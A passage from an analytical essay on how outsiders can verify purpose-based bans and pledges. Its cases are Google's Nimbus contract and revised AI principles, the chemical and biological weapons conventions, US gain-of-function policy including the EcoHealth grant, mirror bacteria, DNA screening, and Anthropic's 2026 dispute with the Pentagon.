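Google has defended Nimbus by saying that the contract "is not directed at" sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This is another purpose clause, which describes what the contract is for without specifying what the customer may do under it. An Israeli finance ministry spokesperson confirmed that amended terms of use exist but are confidential. In a later internal report, Google's staff noted that if the company's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would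 apply.

Microsoft was able to shut off some of the Israeli military's services after its second review, but Google may have had less power to act. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end the service, he said the tender didn't allow it. If he was right, Google signed a contract that kept it from checking or enforcing a promise it had already made about how its technology would be used.

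Some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent audit of how the company determines whether customers' military and surveillance uses contribute to human rights harms. The board recommended voting against the proposal and cited Google's AI principles as one reason that no further oversight was necessary.

Nimbus is also relevant to target selection software, which is in principle the easiest of the three products to judge. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* reproduces an Intercept report that Google gave Nimbus users access to Foundry, a data analysis tool made by the defence contractor Palantir. The report also cites a journalist's finding that the Israeli military used Palantir software extensively for targeting in Gaza. This doesn't establish that anyone used the copy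 of Foundry on Google's cloud to choose targets. Outsiders can learn little about Foundry's purpose from its presence on a server, because Britain's National Health Service also uses it to manage hospital data.

### How Google replaced the bans

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its entire list of "AI applications we will not pursue" from its page, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. A version of the list had ended with the sentence "this list may evolve".

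In *Responsible AI*, a blog post published that day, Google gave as reasons the rapid spread of the technology and a global competition in which it said democracies should lead. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). These are meant to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the new commitments imprecise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

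Google kept parts of the old text, and still considers whether a job needs custom development or general-purpose technology and whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The 2018 principles applied that second test in a separate clause on overall harm, and ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance whatever their benefits. Since 2025 the test has covered everything. In 2024, an outsider who found a Google targeting system could have accused the company of breaking its word, but now they would have to argue that Google misjudged the benefits or never weighed them. In a progress report, Google (2026) describes the revised principles as still guiding its work, and in spring 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

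### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, but it gives outsiders far more to check. It took effect in 1997 and is administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. That exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

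This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a 2000 fact sheet, explains why the treaty needed it. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, but manufacturers also need all three for ordinary products.

The convention doesn't define what a weapons purpose is. It lists the permitted ones, and anything else is forbidden:

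- industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Google's weapons clause allowed everything except technology with a harmful principal purpose, so an accuser had to prove the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a state that holds a toxic chemical to have a legitimate use that fits what it holds. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, points out that this criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. It applied to the Novichok nerve agents, for instance, before states added them to the treaty's lists.

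The test of types and quantities lets an inspector partly check intentions by measuring. Suppose a town's waterworks treats 20 million litres a day with 2 mg of chlorine per litre. It needs 40 kg of chlorine a day, or 14.6 tonnes a year. A store of 15 tonnes fits that purpose, but 500 tonnes would last 34 years, and the owner would have to explain it. The type of chemical also matters, because no waterworks needs any sarin, a nerve agent with virtually no peaceful uses.

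The test is much weaker against small diversions. A 100 kg cylinder of chlorine is two and a half days' supply at the same waterworks, and its absence might look like a bookkeeping error. The Trench wrote about chlorine because the OPCW was investigating its possible use in an attack on Douma, Syria, in April 2018. Releasing chlorine over a town leaves little doubt about the purpose, but that evidence comes only after the ban has failed.

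The Chemical Weapons Convention defines banned munitions and equipment by their design. It covers devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such devices. It doesn't cover a crop-spraying tank designed for pesticides, even though someone could fill the tank with a more dangerous chemical. The convention also covers components separately, so a binary shell, which holds one relatively harmless chemical until a soldier adds another shortly before firing, is a chemical weapon even when empty.

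### Lists, declarations and inspections

Inspectors can't follow every toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals for routine checks. The ban also covers any unlisted toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon. NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the convention, gives the yearly quantities above which the OPCW may inspect a plant.

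| Group | Typical uses | Example | A plant is open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Few or none outside weapons | Sarin | No minimum for declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks and for mustard gas | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, for plastics | 200 tonnes a year |
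| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | Many solvents | 200 tonnes a year |

The duty to declare generally starts at about a tenth of these amounts. Each year a state reports how much of every Schedule 2 chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and breaks down the trade by country. These rules are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

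Such figures allow a simple check. If a country produces 60 tonnes of a chemical and imports 40, then consumes 70 and exports 10, its stocks should have grown by

60 + 40 − 70 − 10 = 20 tonnes

An inspector can ask where the 20 tonnes are. The seller and the buyer both report the shipment, so their trade figures provide a second check. A mismatch gives the OPCW a reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of cheating, since a cargo may leave in December and arrive in January.

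The convention also treats the customer's identity as evidence of purpose. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, member states may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with one another. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if the recipient certifies how it will use them and promises not to pass them on. The certificate is only the recipient's word, but it creates a dated record that investigators can later compare with what the recipient did.

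Routine inspections are cooperative visits to declared plants to confirm the declarations, and the OPCW states that inspectors don't take an investigative approach. Like the nuclear inspections in Iraq, which covered only declared material, these visits can miss undeclared activity. Challenge inspections are supposed to fill that gap, but no state has ever requested one. Routine inspections mostly don't cover chlorine because it isn't on any of the treaty's schedules.

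The OPCW's checks therefore work best against a state that wants a large arsenal, because it would need tonnes of precursors, a plant to make the agent and another to fill the shells. A small group with a cylinder of chlorine is mainly a matter for national police. The convention requires each member to make the banned conduct a crime, so national courts can try people and companies for it.

### The same test without inspectors

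The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it also bans weapons designed to deliver them. It has no inspectorate and does not require states to account for their material each year.

Quantity is also a poorer guide to purpose in biology, because germs multiply. Growing a milligram of bacteria into a kilogram takes about 20 doublings, which is less than a day if they double every hour and have enough food. An inspector who finds a small sample therefore learns little about how much there could be next week. Finding fermenters that could grow a weapon doesn't settle the purpose either, because the same fermenters are also used to make vaccines.

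Outsiders with no right to enter a site can wait years to learn what it is for. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but couldn't inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992.

In the 1990s member states began to negotiate a protocol under which they would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The talks needed consensus, and they collapsed when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because work on a weapon looks like ordinary biology and fits into a small building. They also argued that visits would expose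 secrets about the country's defences against germ weapons and its drug companies' methods. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating required more openness than the United States was willing to accept.

Supporters of the protocol conceded that inspectors would miss things, but thought visits would still make a large programme riskier to run and harder to explain. The size of the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, supports this argument, though it is weaker when applied to a small team.

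American biodefence research showed how hard the purpose test is to apply, even with good information. In September 2001 the press revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested them, without live anthrax, to learn how well they spread their contents. The government considered this work defensive, but critics replied that a bomblet is a device for delivering germs, whoever builds it and for whatever reason. Both readings of the Biological Weapons Convention were reasonable, because it permits germs for protective purposes but bans weapons designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

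Member states put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the group works by consensus and agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements for verification. Delegates also argued over whether a paragraph on trade should refer to "peaceful uses" or to "purposes not prohibited", a phrase that would also cover defensive military work.

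Even a full agreement wouldn't lead to inspections soon, because the draft's provisions on verification mainly set out what another working group would discuss. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and a review conference is to follow in 2027. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a video message to the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance.

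### Quantity, customer, design and testing

A purpose clause is easier to check if the drafters list the permitted purposes and specify what an outsider should expect to see if the promiser complies. The two conventions and Google's record suggest four things to look at.

Quantity is a good sign of purpose when a weapon takes a lot of material and legitimate users need a predictable amount. This is true of many chemicals, less true of germs, and least true of software, which can be copied for free. But cloud companies meter their customers' use, so they could publish a limit in hours of video or in spending. Google's argument about "meaningful" use would have been much stronger if the company had announced a minimum in 2018.

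The customer's identity is often the best evidence of what software is for, because sales leave contracts and invoices. It doesn't prove the purpose, since armies also run hospitals and rescue teams, and a forbidden buyer can purchase through a contractor. The 2024 support request came from a military address but was apparently sent by an employee of a technology firm. A pledge that covers contractors and resellers partly closes this loophole.

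Design features help outsiders verify a ban defined by purpose when only the harmful version of a system needs them. Mountain rescue software has to find people, but it doesn't need to tell a tank from a lorry. Under the convention's test of types, the request for help with armoured vehicles and soldiers would have looked inconsistent with rescue work, however little the account spent. General-purpose models are harder to judge this way, because one model can recognize tanks, lorries and tumours.

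Testing can reveal what a maker wants a product to do. An engineer who measures how often a system detects soldiers presumably wants it to detect them, and open-air trials of a spray are hard to explain as vaccine research. However, companies and laboratories keep most test records private, and defence researchers run some of the same tests as weapons developers.

A company could put all four into one clause:

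> We will not supply video analysis software to armed forces or their contractors, except for search and rescue. For search and rescue, we will supply only models that cannot identify weapons, military vehicles or uniforms, and each customer may analyze no more than 500 hours of footage a month. Each January, an outside auditor with access to our contracts, usage records and test results will publish any exceptions.

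An auditor could check most of this without asking what anyone intended. It would still leave a loophole, because a model that can find a lost climber in the dark can also find a hiding soldier, and 500 hours allows a long search.

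## Research bans that apply before the result is known

Research pledges have to apply to something people can identify while the experiment is still a plan. An engineer who writes software to find people in drone footage knows roughly what it will do before anyone buys it, but a biologist often alters a virus because nobody knows how the altered virus will behave. A ban that applied only once the virus had turned out to be more dangerous would come too late, because by then the virus could escape from the laboratory.

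Drafters of a ban can name types of experiment, name organisms together with the effects to avoid, or ask experts to forecast the result. A forecast can cover work that nobody had thought of when the ban was written, but it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check.

### The Berg letter

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to observe a moratorium on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined in a laboratory from different sources. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain didn't already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria).

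The clause on animal viruses specifies the DNA to be joined, so anyone who knows which pieces a laboratory joined can tell whether it did the experiment, without predicting or knowing the result. The clause on bacteria is a little less clear. It covers plasmids that "might result" in new resistance and exempts combinations of resistance that already exist in nature, so whether it applies can depend on what other biologists have found in the wild.

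Berg and colleagues also worried about the wider group of experiments that join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They asked scientists only to weigh these experiments carefully and not undertake them "lightly", so no outsider could show that a scientist had broken the request.

Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation of the voluntary moratorium, which gave way to official guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* goes further and calls it "universally observed". Nobody inspected any laboratories, so nobody could know that. The lack of known violations is still some evidence of compliance, because few groups could do the experiments, two inventors of the technique had signed the letter, and academic scientists gain little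 from results they can't publish.

### "Approved" and "certified" plasmids

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then issued guidelines that included a rule outsiders could check by comparing dates. Scientists it funded could use only plasmids and similar carriers that its director had certified. In January 1977 an NIH advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it.

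Two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used it anyway, Axel Ullrich to clone the rat gene for insulin and Peter Seeburg to clone the one for growth hormone. News of the committee's decision had reached their building by telephone. Cook-Deegan thinks that Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months, didn't realize that approval and certification were different.

The Berg letter's advice not to act "lightly" would probably have covered the insulin experiment. Two dates were enough to establish a breach of the NIH rule, because the experiments ran from January to March and the director did not certify pBR322 until 7 July.

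The public still took months to find out. Ullrich heard at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid wasn't certified, and an NIH official confirmed it on 1 March. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had talked to NIH's deputy director, then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The university announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* reporter Nicholas Wade broke the story on 30 September. Speed was one clue outsiders could have noticed. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

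The case came up again in the 1990s, in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. The lawsuit brought out new documents, and the judge's decision cast doubt on what the university and NIH had found in their original investigations. The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had done after learning of the mistake, but neither disputed that the researchers had broken the rule.

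Certification was a poor guide to danger, though. According to Cook-Deegan, pBR322 was technically safer than the certified plasmid that Ullrich used afterwards. A paperwork rule can also produce false alarms. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA work at Harvard. His grants for that work stopped for five months while investigators established that his laboratory had followed the safety rules all along.

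More broadly, Cook-Deegan worries that drafters can't foresee the uses of a new technology well enough to word a ban precisely. He suggests having a committee review a broad range of work case by case. That would avoid forbidding something harmless by accident, but outsiders would then have to judge the committee's decisions instead of applying a rule themselves.

### Lists of organisms and effects

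In 2012 the US government adopted a policy for dual-use research in the life sciences. Federally funded research came up for special review if it involved any of 15 listed organisms and toxins and scientists could reasonably expect it to produce any of seven listed effects. The organisms included the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The effects included making an organism easier to transmit or resistant to drugs.

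Readers seldom disagree about the first list, since a laboratory either works with the Ebola virus or it doesn't. The first list also spares most biologists from considering the second. But its 15 entries did not include the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and a newly discovered virus isn't covered until somebody adds it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by covering any toxic chemical without a legitimate use.

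The list of effects is harder to apply. One item is altering an organism's "host range", the species it can infect. Researchers often adapt human viruses to infect mice so they can test vaccines. This alters the host range but usually doesn't make the virus more dangerous to people.

A 2024 policy lengthened both lists and added a separate category for pathogens that might start a pandemic after a laboratory had enhanced them. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

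### Forecasting the result

Other American rules relied mainly on forecasts. They covered "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the airways of mammals. In 2017 a review process replaced the pause. It applied to research that scientists reasonably anticipated would "create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, according to *NIH and EcoHealth Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH.

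An experiment's result doesn't show whether the forecast was reasonable. A committee that expects a harmless virus and gets a dangerous one may have been careless or just unlucky, and it may have been careless even if the virus turns out to be harmless.

Outsiders could learn more from many forecasts than from one. Suppose a committee clears 200 unrelated projects and estimates that each has at most a 2% chance of producing a more dangerous virus. It should then expect no more than

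200 × 0.02 = 4 surprises

If there were 12 surprises, the committee had almost certainly underestimated the risk, because the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand if its estimates were right. But this check works only if the committee writes down a numerical estimate for each project and the laboratories report every surprise. A rule based on what people "reasonably anticipated" doesn't require a numerical estimate.

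### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

In one grant, NIH backed up its forecast with a numerical limit. The grant, which began in 2014, went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do some of the work, which included combining parts of different bat coronaviruses.

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) recounts that in May 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the 2014 funding pause covered its experiments. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop if they grew much better than expected. NIH accepted the forecast and wrote a version of the offer into the grant. If any of the new viruses showed "enhanced virus growth greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain", EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with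 them and send NIH the data. NIH (2021) later described the limit as an extra layer of oversight, added "out of an abundance of caution".

One log is a factor of ten, and the parental backbone strain is the natural virus that supplied most of the new one. The limit was therefore

log₁₀(growth of new virus / growth of parent virus) > 1

The condition didn't specify how or when to measure growth, so it is less precise than it looks. Here are some invented measurements of the virus in infected animals.

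| | Parent virus | New virus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 10,000 | 316,000 | 1.5 logs |
| Day 6 | 6.3 million | 10 million | 0.2 logs |

The new virus exceeds the limit if any day counts, but not if only the last day counts or if the difference is averaged (0.85 logs). The choice of measure mattered in the EcoHealth case because, in the chart that NIH later questioned, the new viruses were far ahead early in the infection but not at the end. The *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), addressed to NIH's acting director, describes the limit as applying to any group of infected mice, though the condition itself doesn't mention mice.

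NIH left the condition out of the May 2017 award notice by mistake and changed its wording when restoring it in June 2018. EcoHealth no longer had to stop, only to notify NIH "immediately". The comparison was now with "wild type strains" instead of the parent virus. In the invented example, if another natural strain had reached 50,000 on day 2, the new virus would be only 0.8 logs ahead of it.

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but HHS OIG found no sign that NIH had done so before July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report on 3 August 2021, 22 months late. NIH concluded that one experiment in the report might have exceeded the limit.

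EcoHealth disagreed and said the chart came from an experiment it had already described in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. NIH's experts thought the chart and the report more likely described two different experiments. If EcoHealth was right, the experiment took place in the year when the award notice lacked the condition, although HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a progress report isn't immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined the process or the deadline. Nuclear inspectors avoided this kind of dispute by defining "timely" as a specific length of time for each type of material.

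NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks in November 2021 to find out whether there had been one experiment or two. NIH (2022) quotes EcoHealth as answering, "We do not have copies of these". EcoHealth forwarded the request to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks. NIH then found that EcoHealth's agreement with the Wuhan institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and in 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

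The late report was much easier to investigate. EcoHealth said NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. House Oversight Democrats published an email from September 2019 in which EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, told colleagues, "I now have to send a report on the last year". They found it hard to believe that EcoHealth had never mentioned a lockout by email.

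HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, EcoHealth dismissed Daszak and promised not to conduct or fund further research on recombinant viruses. Later that month, HHS debarred the group for five years (*Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). The official who made the decision thought EcoHealth's changes came too late to be sincere. The reasons for the debarment included the failure to report the virus growth immediately, the late report, the missing notebooks, and inaccurate claims about the lockout and the two experiments.

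HHS could establish most of this from dates, letters and computer logs. The scientific question remained open because it depended on notebooks in Wuhan, though House Democrats thought the growth described in both annual reports arguably exceeded the limit. The case doesn't show that the grant caused the COVID-19 pandemic. NIH found that the project's viruses were genetically very distant from the one behind COVID-19. The House Democrats found no evidence of a link, but said their analysis would be incomplete until the institute released its records.

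### The 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the policy on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The order had defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that the order's list of covered activities resembled the effects in earlier policies. The new policy keeps seven outcomes much like those of 2012 but drops the list of organisms, so a biologist who works on a plant fungus can no longer rule out coverage just by checking that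 list. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to a risk-based approach.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. An outsider needs different evidence for each part of the quoted phrase.

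| Wording | What an outsider needs to know | When the evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| "seeks" | What the researchers are trying to do | Before the experiment, if their proposal is candid |
| "achieves" | What the organism can do now that it couldn't do before | After the experiment |
| "has a substantial risk of achieving" | How likely experts think the outcome is | Before the experiment, but experts may disagree |

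Research that only has the "potential" for such an outcome can go ahead if an independent federal board decides that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't define "substantial risk". If three experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 2%, 10% and 30%, one might see no need for review, another might send the project to the board, and the third might call it prohibited.

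The policy also calls for reviewers to weigh potential medical benefits against the harm to society. Yet it opens by describing dangerous research as work that nobody should do "in any circumstance". A researcher developing a vaccine could therefore cite the passage on benefits to defend work that a critic could argue the opening forbids.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters. One supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 will stay paused for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

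The policy is more specific about procedure. Researchers must state in writing whether their work meets either definition. If a project may have become dangerous research, they must halt it and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. That deadline is clearer than the "immediately" in EcoHealth's grant, although the 24 hours start only when the researcher recognizes the danger.

The review board may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers deny doing such work. If it audited a full quarter each year and caught half of the false statements it examined, a laboratory that filed one false statement a year would have a 12.5% chance of exposure each time. Over five years the chance would be

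1 − (1 − 0.125)^5 ≈ 49%

But "may" and "up to" also allow the board to audit none.

A false statement could lead to a fraud case, because the policy makes compliance a condition that matters to the government's decision to pay. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The case would be much easier to win if the researcher had hidden a result than if they had honestly judged a 10% risk to be insubstantial.

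The policy covers research that receives federal money. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must also report dangerous work that others pay for, but the government only encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures. Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The guidance could still define "substantial" more clearly.

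### Where to stop short of mirror bacteria

The same footnoted list of outcomes covers mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of life's molecules could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but natural organisms use only one form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and microbes that limit the growth of natural bacteria might be unable to attack it.

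In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They asked funders not to support research aimed at creating them, but they didn't want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could become medicines.

The pledge "We will not create mirror bacteria" is clearer than a promise not to make viruses more dangerous, because nobody has to predict how much harm the result would do. However, it covers only the last step, so a laboratory could make every component and publish the instructions without breaking the pledge, leaving someone else to assemble the parts.

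Scientists have since debated which earlier step should be the limit. One candidate is building a mirror ribosome, the mirror image of the structure that makes proteins in a cell. This would bring scientists much closer to making a mirror bacterium, but it could also help chemists produce mirror proteins for drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Banning mirror ribosomes would therefore stop some useful work long before anyone could make a living mirror cell.

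| What the pledge rules out | Would readers agree on a breach? | Permitted research and its risks |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror bacterium | Mostly, though they might argue about a cell that can't reproduce | Everything up to the last step |
| Any research that aims at a mirror bacterium | Only if they agree on the laboratory's aim | The same components, if the laboratory wants them for something else |
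| A working mirror ribosome | Yes, if the pledge defines a test for "working" | Most mirror molecules, but not this way of producing them |
| Any mirror protein | Yes, if the pledge defines how long a protein is | Very little, which would end an existing field of drug research |

The mirror ribosome seems the best of these limits for verification, since it is a specific object and comes before the most dangerous step. Outsiders would still depend on laboratories to publish their work or open their records. A drafter would also have to check that there was no practical way to make a mirror bacterium without first making a mirror ribosome.

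The 2026 policy bans federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", but only in a footnote to the outcome about making an agent more harmful. A laboratory that applies for money to create one is clearly seeking a banned outcome, but whether the ban covers building a mirror ribosome to make drugs depends on whether the work carries a "substantial risk" of creating a mirror organism. Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagree about the funding ban.

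### Promises about DNA suppliers

In voluntary commitments published in March 2024, scientists who use AI to design new proteins made a general promise to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. They also made a more checkable promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences in line with industry standards.

The general promise relies on a forecast and leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, the promise allows an experiment with a 10% chance of disaster. "Overall" lets a scientist weigh expected medical benefits against possible deaths. Almost any useful tool could also enable some misuse.

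The promise about suppliers applies when a laboratory orders DNA. This is a convenient point because a protein design on a computer can't infect or poison anyone, and a laboratory usually needs physical DNA to make the protein. An auditor can compare the laboratory's invoices with a list of suppliers that screen their orders, without predicting what any of the proteins will do. If five of a laboratory's 200 orders went to suppliers that don't screen, an auditor who read 40 orders at random would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of them.

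The pledge would be easier to check if it named the screening standard and required signatories to keep their invoices. It should also cover DNA that a laboratory makes on its own machine or receives from a colleague, since neither involves an outside supplier. Even then, an auditor could confirm that every order was screened but not that every protein was safe, because a new design may not resemble any known danger.

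## Qualifying words and references to existing law

Adding "mass" to a ban on surveillance narrows the ban and requires someone to decide how much surveillance counts as mass. Similarly, the meaning of a company's promise not to help with "unlawful" surveillance depends on whoever interprets the law. If the customer is a government, that government usually interprets the law first.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google negotiated wording of this kind with the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google claimed to have the same limits. Their terms differ mainly in who decides what the wording means.

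### The demand for "any lawful use"

By January 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two prohibitions, on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other accounts call them limits on mass *domestic* surveillance and *fully* autonomous weapons, which differ slightly in scope. A limit on surveillance of Americans would cover an American journalist in Berlin but not a Brazilian student in Boston, while a limit on domestic surveillance would cover the student but not the journalist.

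Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to either limit. The court found that both limits were purely contractual, and that the company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A tool in the military version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. A promise to obey the law could not address the second concern, which was about surveillance that is legal.

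On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

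Anthropic sued over both designations, and the lawsuits depended partly on definitions. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a product, while the other covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "manipulate" it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

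On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Openly limiting a product's use could therefore count as manipulating it. Judge Karen Henderson, who had the same facts before her, dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". She thought it had to involve deception, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage".

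On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Either way, the litigation probably won't establish how much surveillance is "mass", because the parties are fighting over whether the government may punish a company for insisting on a limit on mass surveillance, and nobody has asked the judges to rule that the Pentagon crossed that limit.

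### OpenAI's first clauses

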